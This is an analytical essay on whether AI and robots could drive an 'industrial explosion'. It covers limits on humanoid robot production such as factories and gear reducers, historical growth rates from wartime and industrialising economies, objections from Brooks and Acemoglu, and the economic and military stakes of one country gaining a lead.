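**Factories.** Denain and Rivière estimate that new factories would take six to nine months to open in China if money is no object, and more than two years in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant would take six to ten months. Until the new plants opened, output could not grow much faster than it does now.

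One estimate of how many plants the industry would need assumes that RoboFab eventually reaches 60% of its target. It would then make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would require 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. RoboFab's current output is at most a twelfth of the assumed level, so the estimate relies on humanoid makers becoming about as efficient as car makers.

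**Gears.** The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer is a set of gears that trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs one at each major joint. The study assumes a fairly simple robot without dexterous hands:

| Type of reducer | Made per year | Needed per humanoid | Most humanoids per year |
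|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints such as the thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, for joints such as the elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for joints such as the wrists | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The cap of 500,000 is about 30 times the output of 2025. It is generous in that it assumes the world's entire supply goes to humanoids, when industrial arms and four-legged robots need reducers too. Denain and Rivière say that better hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, present supply would be enough for only about 210,000 humanoids a year.

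Other parts would run short later. Current supplies of torque sensors and precise position sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of servo motors would be enough for 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings would not limit production.

The cap can rise because making reducers requires no clean rooms and accuracy only to within micrometres, a thousand times coarser than the nanometres of chip-making. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing expansion plans. If demand surges, they think it could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

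### Scenarios for 2030

The study's scenarios assume that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They also assume that money is unlimited, but that human engineers and workers still run everything and robots don't speed up the building of more robots. The table gives the yearly production rate at the end of 2030.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Difficult |
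|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Based on the wartime comparison alone, production would reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière give lower figures because building factories and expanding the supply of gears would take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of production at full speed.

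These scenarios are not forecasts, since the study doesn't estimate whether or when robots will become capable enough to cause such a jump. IDC forecasts that just over 510,000 humanoids will ship in 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's Unitree launches IPO process amid humanoid robotics boom* (2026). This implies growth of almost 95% a year, or a doubling about every 12 months. Present reducer output is almost enough for that many humanoids, but not for the millions in the study's scenarios.

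Even the higher scenarios are modest compared with an industrial explosion. Binder's plan for the American economy has about 20 million robots around its fourth year. At 5 to 10 million a year, the whole world would need two to four years to build that many.

### What the robots can do

The jump in demand depends on robots becoming useful, and the best recent results are encouraging. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This was a proof of concept, but the robot was in a real factory doing work that people are paid to do.

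A success rate of 96% is still low for unattended work. If it means that one attempt in 25 fails, a robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift fails 40 times. One person could perhaps supervise several such robots if the robots detected their own mistakes and stopped. A robot that packed the wrong part without detecting the mistake would cause more trouble later.

General-purpose language models can also control robots, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The simulation leaves out worn joints, slippery parts and much else that goes wrong in a factory. But a model that can control a new type of robot without years of specialised development could make robots useful for many more jobs.

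Ordinary customers have seen little of this growth so far. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says companies are only piloting humanoids, and that cost, technology and market acceptance still limit their use (胡, 2026, *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*). In late October 2026, Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) likewise described shows and research as the main uses of Unitree's robots.

### Brooks's objections

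In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks expects all this to take decades. One of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. He argues that getting a machine to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. He writes that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Technologies such as electrification and container shipping needed more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the world economy.

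Brooks's main example is the driverless car. He heard a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich in 1987 and rode in a predecessor of Waymo's taxis in 2012. In 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars, and people still intervened remotely when Waymo's cars got stuck.

Brooks's history is strong evidence about reliability, and it suggests that the jump in demand for robots may come late. It is weak evidence about how fast factories could then respond, because carmakers could have built millions of driverless cars if the software had been ready. The wartime cases show that production of complicated machines can grow severalfold a year when buyers are desperate for them.

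Brooks also dismisses many demonstrations as "humanoid theater", staged in tidy rooms with wide walkways and no people around. He predicts dexterous robot hands won't be generally available before 2030, and hopes they will be by 2040. Denain and Rivière think robots could spread without such hands, because warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require them. They also think better software can make up for crude hardware, and cite Physical Intelligence, whose robots do precise work with simple grippers.

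That may be enough for a boom in robots, but full automation would also require them to thread cables, free jammed parts and repair other machines. The Mercedes-Benz trial shows that robots can do one kind of factory work outside a staged demonstration, but not whether their hands are dexterous enough for these harder tasks.

### Robots in robot factories

At the Japanese company Fanuc, robotic arms assemble other arms. In 2003 the magazine *Business 2.0* reported that they built about 50 a day and could run for up to 30 days without supervision. People still had to service the machines between runs and design the products and production line.

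Humanoid factories plan to employ more people. RoboFab expects to have 500 staff when it reaches its full target of 10,000 robots a year, or about 100 hours of work per robot. Denain and Rivière use figures from battery and car plants to estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, or 8 to 24 hours per robot. They note that RoboFab's plan implies far more labor per robot, but expect larger factories to need less.

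At either figure, a capable robot working around the clock would finish final assembly in a few days at most. Replacing human assemblers with robots would therefore speed up production only slightly. Robots would help more in plants that make reducers and other scarce parts, and in building new factories. Denain and Rivière expect this effect to matter only after manufacturers have deployed many capable robots, so their 2030 scenarios leave it out.

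## The fastest industrial expansions in history

An economy that doubled every year would grow faster than any large economy on record. Single industries have grown that fast. American aircraft makers, for example, doubled their output about once a year from 1940 to 1944. But the American economy as a whole did not double within five years, even during the war.

### Whole economies

The table shows some of the fastest periods of growth in large economies. The figures are for real GDP or national income, except for the Soviet Union, where they are for industrial output. The figures for South Korea and China are official and rounded.

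| Economy | Population at start | Growth per year | Doubling time at that pace | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1940–44 | 132 million | 15% | 4.9 years | Military orders fell |
| Soviet Union, 1928–37 | About 150 million | 12% | 6.1 years | Terror and preparation for war |
| Japan, 1961–70 | 94 million | 10.7% | 6.8 years | The oil crisis of 1973 |
| South Korea, 1964–79 | 28 million | 10–11% | 7 years | An oil crisis and political turmoil |
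| China, 1991–96 | 1.15 billion | 12% | 6 years | Tighter credit to curb inflation |

The United States came closest to doubling in five years. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*, output grew by 77% from 1940 to 1944 and by 92% from 1939 to 1944. The fastest year was 1942, at 18.9%. Output then fell by 13% in three years and did not pass its 1944 level until 1951. (Some economies have rebounded faster after wartime destruction, but they were partly putting surviving factories and workers back to use.)

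The American figures also include some recovery, because the Depression had left many workers and plants idle. Rockoff (1995), in *From Plowshares to Swords*, finds that idle resources mattered while the country was rearming, but relatively little once it was at war. Wartime output is hard to measure because many contracts paid manufacturers their costs plus a profit. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, report an estimate by the economist Simon Kuznets that war industries were about 75% as efficient as comparable peacetime ones in early 1943. Valuing weapons at what they cost to make would therefore exaggerate growth.

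Soviet industry grew fast, but the economy as a whole did not. The 12% in the table comes from *Aggregative Growth Trends* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962), which uses the researchers' own index, built from Soviet production data of doubtful reliability. *The Soviet economy* (Davies, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) finds that total output per person was no higher in 1932 than in 1913. It then rose by roughly 60% in five years, or nearly 10% a year, before stalling again. Part of that rise was recovery from a famine that had killed up to six million people.

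### Single products

Output of individual products has grown much faster. The aircraft and ship numbers below come from *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field, 2018), and the wind and solar rate comes from *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022). The figures for steel, batteries and electric cars are rounded industry totals.

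| Product | Starting size | Fastest growth | How long it lasted | What slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American aircraft | 6,086 in 1940 | 3.2-fold in 1941 | Doubled about yearly until 1944 | Fewer orders |
| Liberty ships (American cargo ships) | None before 1941 | From zero to 2,710 in all by 1945 | Ship output grew until late 1943 | A switch to faster ships, then the end of the war |
| American synthetic rubber | Very little | 4.65-fold a year | The early war years | New plants caught up with demand |
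| Chinese steel | 130 million tonnes in 2000 | About 22% a year | Five years, then somewhat slower | A weaker construction market |
| Wind and solar power | About 5 gigawatts in 1995 | 39% a year on average | Until 2010 | A larger base |
| Electric cars | 3 million sold in 2020 | More than doubled in 2021 | One year; about 25% by 2024 | A larger base and lower subsidies |
| Electric-car batteries | 330 gigawatt-hours in 2021 | 65% in 2022 | One year; about 25% by 2024 | Slower growth in car sales |
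| American AI computing | – | Doubled every seven months | 2024 and 2025 | Still growing in 2025 |

Solar power alone still grew by 28% in 2025, from a base several hundred times larger than the 1995 total for wind and solar. Its growth has been slower than that of aircraft production in the war, but has lasted much longer.

American aircraft output grew 16-fold in four years, the same pace as an economy that doubles every year. Counting planes understates this growth because factories shifted towards heavy bombers, but it also overstates it because many planes were not ready for use when they left the factory. Mass production could not keep up with the military's requests for changes, so pilots flew thousands of new planes straight to modification centres, where workers replaced equipment.

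The expansion also did not have to wait for new designs. According to Field, every widely used American military aircraft had been designed before the war, and nearly all had already flown. A machine economy would have the same advantage if it copied existing equipment, but not if it first had to develop a robot able to do every job.

### Why a product can outgrow its economy

Aircraft makers could grow so quickly because they drew workers, metal and machine tools from the rest of the economy. In 1941, transport equipment other than cars accounted for 2.2% of American manufacturing output. By 1944, as ship and aircraft production surged, its share had risen more than ninefold to 20.7%. The share couldn't have grown by the same factor again, because it would have reached 195%. By 1948, it had fallen back to 2.7%.

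The US car industry gave up the most for the war effort. In 1939 it used 18% of the country's steel, 80% of its rubber and 34% of its lead. In February 1942 the government stopped production of cars and commercial trucks, and manufacturers sent half-finished vehicles and specialised tools to be melted down. Factories also stopped making refrigerators and washing machines. Investment outside the war effort fell from $20.9 billion in 1941 to $2.7 billion in 1943.

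A whole economy has nowhere to draw from except abroad. Growth therefore slows as the count widens to include the industries that supply a booming one and those that shrink to make room for it:

| What is counted | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| American aircraft, 1940–44 | 16-fold in four years | 1 year |
| American war-related manufacturing, mining and construction, 1939–44 | Doubled | 5 years |
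| The whole American economy, 1939–44 | 92% in five years | 5.3 years |
| Soviet civilian transport equipment, 1928–37 | 42% a year | 2 years |
| All Soviet civilian machinery, 1928–37 | 31% a year | 2.6 years |
| All Soviet industry, 1928–37 | 12% a year | 6.1 years |
| Soviet consumer goods, 1928–37 | 5.5% a year | 13 years |

The figure for war-related industries comes from a magazine article, New Politics' *The Planning and Politics of Transformation*, which is a weaker source than the others. The Soviet figures show the same pattern over a longer period in peacetime. Soviet planners put machinery before food and clothing. Binder's planner also expands machinery first, but without cutting household consumption.

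The comparison with a machine economy is partly unfair to the past, because bombers can't be used to build more bombers. The American wartime expansion therefore added far less to later capacity than its size suggests. After the war, workers in Arizona stripped the engines from surplus planes, cut up the airframes and melted them into aluminium ingots. An economy that put the same effort into machine tools and power plants could have used them to keep growing.

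Low investment also limited growth. By the growth formula from the first section, a country that invests 40% of its output, with a capital-output ratio of 3 and 5% depreciation, can grow only about 8% a year through capital accumulation, even with unlimited workers. No large economy has come close to the low capital-output ratio and full reinvestment that yearly doubling requires. Slow growth in the past therefore fits the formula and does not show that a machine economy would also grow slowly.

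### How growth slows as an industry gets larger

New technologies usually follow an S-shaped curve. Odenweller and colleagues use a version of the logistic curve, in which the growth rate depends on how close an industry is to its ceiling:

yearly growth = *b* × (1 − *C*/*C*ₘₐₓ)

Here *C* is the industry's present size, *C*ₘₐₓ is the maximum size its market will support and *b* is its annual growth rate when it is still tiny. If *b* is 100%, an industry grows by 99% a year at 1% of its maximum size, by 50% at half and by 10% at nine-tenths.

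The ceiling of an S-curve can rise over time. Odenweller and colleagues assume that it does for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The market for hydrogen made this way barely exists yet, and they expect the ceiling to rise as governments create demand. In a machine economy, growth in each industry would likewise raise demand for the products of the others, so balanced growth needn't slow at the point where an S-curve for steel or solar panels does. It would slow when the whole economy approached a limit it couldn't raise, such as the supply of land.

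Odenweller and colleagues then compare ordinary growth with growth in emergencies and other exceptional cases:

| Type of growth | Average *b* per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar power, worldwide | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Wind and solar power, European Union | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Exceptional cases | 126% | 10 months |

The exceptional cases include wartime aircraft and Liberty ships, nuclear power in France, high-speed rail in China, and smartphones. The average of 126% is a poor guide to most of them. Only American wartime production exceeded 100% a year, so a few cases pull the average up. (Covid vaccinations grew much faster, but Odenweller and colleagues leave them out as too different.)

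Most of these rates also measure growth in the total number in existence rather than in yearly output, which makes growth from a small base look faster. If a factory makes 1,000 units in its first year and 1,000 in its second, the total doubles even though output hasn't grown. The aircraft figures in this section don't have this problem because they count planes made each year.

The European Union aims to have 100 gigawatts of electrolyser capacity by 2030. In the model, it has a 0.2% chance of reaching this target if electrolysers grow like wind and solar power, and a 49% chance if they grow at emergency rates. So far, even ordinary growth has been hard to achieve. Companies had announced 7.1 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide for 2023, but only about 0.92 gigawatts opened on time.

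For a machine economy, the historical record is least encouraging on energy. Carbon Brief's *Can green hydrogen grow fast enough for 1.5C* describes doubling capacity every year as unprecedented for energy technologies. Binder's economy would have to double its whole power supply every year, starting from an industry that is already enormous. Wartime aircraft production is a weak precedent because aircraft makers started small and could take electricity from other users.

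### What held past expansions back

If permits, construction, supply chains, coordination and finance limited past expansions, robots would face many of the same constraints, and historical growth rates would be a rough upper bound. If the main constraint was a shortage of trained workers, full automation would remove it. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that even before robots replace human workers, AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing them. Their estimate combines a sixfold gain from better workers and better-run firms with a rough doubling as office workers move to manual jobs.

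Historians usually name several constraints at once:

| Case | Constraints named | Would full automation remove them? |
|---|---|---|
| American aircraft | Training recruits; opening new plants | Training yes, construction only in part |
| American cargo ships | Learning the work; steel; later engines, skill and management | Partly |
| American munitions as a whole | Construction time; confused priorities; later a lack of orders | Partly |
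| Soviet industry | Supply of workers; poor incentives; harvests; terror | Supply of workers yes, bad government no |
| Wind and solar power | Cost; policy support; size of the market | Partly |
| Electrolysers | High costs; weak demand; late subsidies | Partly |

**Training.** The American shipyards and aircraft factories are good evidence for the labour explanation. Output per worker in the shipyards fell at first, while recruits learned the work and the first ships were still unfinished. Aircraft factories hired inexperienced people ahead of demand, and experienced workers spent much of their time teaching them. Robots that shared software could skip most of this training.

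Landon-Lane and Rockoff also find that munitions output grew faster in months when more people had been unemployed. This is consistent with a labour shortage slowing growth, but the evidence is weak because unemployment fell as the mobilisation went on. Any other cause of slower growth in the later months would produce the same pattern.

Labour was in short supply, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that munitions also arrived slowly at first because factories and weapons took time to build. They find that output of most types of munitions clearly accelerated in January 1942, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, but output of vehicles did not. The army could buy trucks from civilian production lines without waiting for new plants. By late 1943 most output had stopped growing because the government needed less, so nobody knows how much further it could have grown.

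The American war effort also offers a rough test of whether better planning speeds up industrial expansion. Officials gave so many contracts the highest priority that the rating became almost worthless, so the government introduced the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed steel, copper and aluminium. Monthly munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943, so most of the expansion didn't depend on better central coordination. Many historians nevertheless credit the plan with the rise in annual output from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943. AI might coordinate production far better than wartime officials could, but the American record doesn't show how much that would help.

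**Finance.** Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the US mobilisation for the Second World War to a gold rush, in which high prices drew in firms and workers. The aluminium company Alcoa had faced criticism for expanding too slowly, when it was unsure whether anyone would buy the metal. Once the government offered contracts with good profits and little risk, Alcoa built new plants, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943. Robots would not have removed Alcoa's uncertainty about demand, and investors in a machine economy would face the same uncertainty.

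The Soviet Union of the 1930s comes closest to showing what happens when an industrial economy suddenly gets many more workers. Famine drove millions of peasants into the towns, and the state forced up production with compulsory quotas. On Nutter and colleagues' figures, industrial employment multiplied by 2.3 between 1928 and 1937 and output by 2.8, so output per worker rose by only 23%. The true rise may be smaller, because Nutter and colleagues think they undercounted workers in the later years.

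Soviet industrial growth thus came mostly from extra workers, which supports the view that labour had been scarce. Even with these workers, industry took six years to double. Davies and colleagues blame much of this poor result on the state for destroying people's reasons to work, save and innovate. Robots would arrive trained and wouldn't need those incentives, so they should do better than hungry peasants in their first factory jobs. But their managers could still build the wrong plants, and a government could disrupt production as Stalin's did.

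The effect of labour in these cases cannot be fully separated from that of the other constraints, because the emergencies that brought in workers also brought money, orders and new factories. Aircraft production shows that firms can double output every year for four years, even with untrained workers, if other industries release enough materials and machinery. The Soviet case shows that more workers alone are not enough. No country has yet combined plentiful skilled labour with the reinvestment of nearly all its output.

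## The argument for an industrial explosion and the objections

The argument for an industrial explosion is that AI would supply plentiful skilled workers and that competition would drive reinvestment. It has four premises:

1. AI comes to do all the cognitive work that people do, at a competitive cost.
2. AI that can do this can also control robots well enough to replace physical labour.
3. Robots, factories, mines and power plants can then make everything needed to build more of themselves.
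4. The owners of these machines reinvest much of what they produce.

If all four hold, physical output doubles in about a year, and in less time as technology improves.

### Which premises carry the weight

The third premise has the most evidence. Today's industries as a whole already make the equipment they use, and Binder's input-output tables show how fast they could copy it if labour were nearly free. The fourth premise mostly affects how fast the economy grows, since an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double in about two years.

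Most of the disagreement is about the first two premises. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* says the usual forecasts of slow growth implicitly predict that full automation will not happen, and accepts that they may be right. The trend favours the first premise. In August 2026 Binder noted that AI was producing original proofs on long-standing mathematical problems and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. But he thought AI systems were still far from doing everything people can do, and he had failed to automate his own job.

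Binder supports the second premise by arguing that remote work already demands most of the skills a robot needs. An AI that could do every remote job would have to master animation and mechanical engineering, which require spatial reasoning and a good sense of how objects move. Crude hands would be enough for many tasks. People with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, can farm and weld. This comparison slightly overstates what robots could do with such hands, because these people can still feel with the rest of their bodies. Davidson and Hadshar are more cautious and expect AI to learn physical tasks later than cognitive ones, partly because recordings of physical work are expensive to collect.

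How much the second premise adds to the first depends on what "all cognitive work" means. If the phrase includes operating a robot by remote control, the second premise follows from the first almost by definition, but the first becomes harder to satisfy. If it means only office work, AI could satisfy the first premise years before the second.

Binder's growth rates are therefore conditional on the four premises. As Grilo pointed out in his comment on Moorhouse's interview, they are little help in estimating how likely an explosion is. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, all four would have a 41% chance of being true together. Input-output tables can raise confidence in the third premise but not in the first two.

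### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages:

| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following instructions from AI | Output rises about tenfold, once |
| Autonomous factories | Robots and other machines | Output doubles about once a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Machines that build on a very small scale | Output doubles in days or weeks |

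In the first stage, workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch their work and advise them in real time. AI would also redesign factory processes and coordinate large projects.

The tenfold estimate is probably too high. It assumes that better-run firms would triple output, but the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* imply that better management would raise factory output by less than 20%. More and better workers would also have to share the same machines. If better work and the move of office workers to manual jobs quadrupled effective labour while the stock of machines stayed fixed, output would rise only 2.5-fold under the textbook rule from the first section. With the smaller management gain included, output would roughly triple. Extra shifts on machines that now stand idle at night could raise it somewhat further.

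The second stage would arrive gradually, as robots took over one task after another. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to start later than growth in AI's cognitive abilities and to be slower at first. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it is trained, but building millions of robots takes years even with a perfect design. Training an AI also takes months, less time than building a complex factory.

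Physical growth may take longer to start than growth in AI software, but it may also be less likely to stall. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives roughly even odds that AI research could keep accelerating through better software alone. The number of robots that build more robots can keep growing at a steady rate without new discoveries.

### Are living things a fair guide?

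Davidson and Hadshar base their top speed, a doubling in days or weeks, on biology. Bacteria can double within hours, but a machine as simple as a bacterium might never be able to build a complex economy, so they look at animals with brains. At 29°C, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population with unlimited food could double in little more than a day. Rats are stronger and more intelligent, and in good conditions their numbers double in about six weeks.

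Machines could in principle replicate faster than these speeds, which Davidson and Hadshar treat as an upper bound, because evolution did not necessarily find the fastest possible replicator. The fly example also does not show that an industrial economy could grow at the same pace.

The main problem is closure, since laboratory flies eat sugar and yeast that other organisms have made, much as Feynman's Autofac receives finished steel and electronics. A fly also makes only more flies, while an industrial economy has to smelt aluminium, etch chips and build power lines. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI could direct fast-replicating machines to switch to building more complex ones, but they acknowledge that nobody can program a fruit fly this way.

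Algae are a better comparison because they collect their own energy. The fastest-growing species double every couple of hours. But *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* points out that algae can't generate electricity, hold a large structure together or move energy over long distances.

Advanced nanotechnology might avoid these weaknesses. Its most ambitious form, atomically precise manufacturing, would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. Living cells show that some version of this is possible, since they assemble proteins by following molecular instructions. But proteins cover only a narrow range of products, and cells build them from ingredients already dissolved in the surrounding fluid.

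Even perfect manufacturing would need energy. In Part 4, Binder recalculates his one-year solar power system on the assumption that every material takes only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. The energy payback time falls from 10.4 days to 3.4 with storage and 1,000 km of transmission, and to 0.4 days if the system needs neither. Once Binder includes the time needed to process materials and wait for sunrise, even the version without storage or transmission takes almost a day to double, not counting the factories.

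The laws of physics therefore allow a machine economy to double in days if its machines can do all their work close to where they collect sunlight, but nobody has designed such an economy. The estimate of about a year requires less exotic technology and does not depend on whether doubling in days is achievable.

### Economists who expect small gains

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less from AI. Binder cites his 2024 estimate that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over a decade. Binder objects that the estimate is essentially based on AI staying at its 2023 abilities.

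Estimates of this kind multiply the share of work that AI affects by the savings on that work. If AI took over 5% of the economy's tasks and made them 20% cheaper, the gain would be 1%. The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only a single improvement to an economy that still depends on human workers, and leaves out the possibility that machines could make more workers. The estimates also assumed AI would be less capable than it now is, although an AI that can write software and prove theorems may still affect few tasks in construction or mining.

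Other forecasts assume more capable AI. In simulations of 2025 to 2045, the research organisation RAND found that AI agents could raise economic growth by 3.8 percentage points. Added to 2% annual growth, that would double the economy in about 12 years. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, growth also stays slow until machines can do the last tasks.

### Who would buy the output?

A reader of Part 1 asked why consumption would not limit growth. The reader argued that firms make things because somebody eventually wants them, and that nobody needs a new car every other day.

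In a machine economy growing at its maximum rate, firms would sell machine tools and power plants to other firms, which would use them to make more of both. These sales would keep factories busy, but they don't fully explain where demand would ultimately come from, because an investor who cares only about profit will build a steel mill only if someone will eventually pay for something made with the steel.

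Ordinary consumer demand could support the first few doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, or at least three doublings. But people also need money to buy things. Another reader pointed out that wages might fall just as the investment boom drove up interest rates and the prices of energy and materials, which would hurt households with debts. Governments could tax the owners of machines and pay everyone an income, but that would be a political choice, not an automatic result of growth.

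After ten or twenty doublings, demand would have to come from somewhere else. Others in the discussion suggested arms races, or owners who wanted to remake the world to fit an ideology, because neither has a natural limit. The reader who raised the question replied that these were special cases rather than an extension of the normal economy. This objection is a good reason to doubt that growth would continue until it hit physical limits, but a weaker reason to doubt the first tenfold expansion.

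### Competition and saving

Rivals that fear falling behind may reinvest far more than households would choose. On Binder's growth rates, with emergency utilisation and construction lags, an economy that reinvested everything would grow 19-fold in five years, compared with fivefold for one that consumed as much as households wanted.

Such a gap could favour dictatorships. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that authoritarian governments might be able to force a higher saving rate or ignore environmental rules, which could shift power away from democracies, perhaps decisively.

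History only partly supports this fear. The Soviet government forced up investment in the 1930s, but industry still took six years to double. Democracies can also cut consumption when they feel threatened, as the United States did during the Second World War.

A reader of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes another weakness of central control. Prices help to calculate an efficient plan, and they also reveal what people want. A very capable AI might calculate better than a market and could find out for itself what it takes to make a chair, but it would have more trouble finding out how much a particular person wanted one. This matters more once an economy has to serve consumers than while it mainly makes machines for its own use.

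Competition between firms can also discourage investment, because a company that expects its rivals to flood the market may decide not to build. Competition between states is the stronger reason to expect high saving, because a government that fears its neighbour may keep investing even when returns are poor.

### Regulation and refusal

Governments could slow or forbid a machine economy, but Binder thinks they would struggle to stop one everywhere because competition makes restraint unstable. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. If the United States refused to build them but China went ahead, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would fail unless they stopped every other country from importing or developing the technology. Binder also made this argument in his interview with Moorhouse.

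The argument works better against local bans than against controls on supply. A small country that welcomed the robots would still need chips, lithography machines and advanced AI, which only a few countries can provide. The United States has already used this power. Binder himself mentions that it put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's release. But those controls were temporary, and governments would have to keep a ban in place for decades while the rewards for breaking it grew.

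Ordinary rules could slow growth even if nobody decided to stop it. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that high-voltage power lines routinely take seven to ten years or more, including permits, environmental review and lawsuits. If the economy doubled every year, a line that took seven years would have to serve an economy 128 times as large as when it was proposed. Factories could avoid some of this delay by generating their own power on site, but they would need permits too. Binder's faster estimates assume no wait for permits, so they apply to a country that has rewritten its rules.

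### Slow adoption

Firms often take decades to adopt a new technology, and Brooks argues that this holds for robots. Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He writes that a few more years make little difference when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He adds that firms would adopt AI workers more easily than they adopted cars or trains, because it would be more like hiring skilled people. Generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

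The speed at which people adopted generative AI is good evidence about software but weak evidence about robots, because users can try software on devices they already own, while somebody has to build, install and maintain robots. Binder is right that a delay wouldn't change how fast a fully automated economy could grow. But it could give governments time to write rules and rivals time to catch up, and several of the predicted consequences depend on how far ahead the leader gets.

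### What a lead would be worth

Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. This advantage is very sensitive to the doubling time. If household consumption lengthens the doubling time to 2.2 years, as in one of Binder's cases, the same head start means 1.9 times the production.

The head start would also be worth less at the beginning. In Binder's plan for today's economy, electricity takes about four years to double the first time. A country two years into the transition would have many more machine tools than its rival, but less than twice as much power.

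At a constant growth rate, a lead stays the same size in proportion. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if larger economies grew faster, as they might if experience and research kept improving the machines. It uses the formula

*Y* = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. Suppose *k* is 0.1 per year and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. After four years the larger produces 10 and the smaller 1.67, so a twofold lead has become sixfold.

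Trade weakens this argument. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the other countries could trade with one another and grow as a single larger economy. To outgrow them all, a country or alliance would need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is possible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable gain would take the United States to around 70%.

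A leader would also depend on imports. Forethought imagines that suddenly ending trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, because no country makes everything it needs. A leader might accept such a loss if its economy could recover within a few years, or it could end trade gradually.

Forethought finds most convincing the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Countries that are behind can adopt technology without inventing it, as Japan and China did. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An American AI might direct German workers in German factories to build the first advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through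 a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

A reply under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that spying and imitation happen at human speed, so rivals would fall further behind a leader advancing 100 times faster than normal. But this assumes that the rivals would lack comparable AI. Even slightly worse AI could help them copy faster too.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, simulated competition between two economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some, the spread of technology and the difficulty of expanding capital quickly let the follower catch up. In others, even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance, as success in using AI paid for more hardware and wider use provided data for improving the AI. The follower had a much better chance of preventing this dominance if it acted while the gap was small. The results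 show that either outcome is possible, but not how likely each is in reality. The model has a single good and assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and works reliably.

### Armies and citizens

Military power has usually required many people, both to fight and to make weapons. Binder argues that a small country with automated industry could produce more firepower than a much more populous one without it. Forethought's podcast suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology and be enough for military dominance.

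This second claim does not follow from Binder's calculation, in which growth produces more equipment but not better equipment. His own claim is more plausible, but a small country would begin with little industry. If it had a twentieth of its rival's capital, it would need 4.3 doublings to catch up, even if the rival's capital did not grow. A large neighbour could automate too, or attack before the new factories made much difference. Nuclear weapons could also deter an enemy with far more drones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that effective missile defences might remove this protection, and that fear of losing it could tempt a country to strike first.

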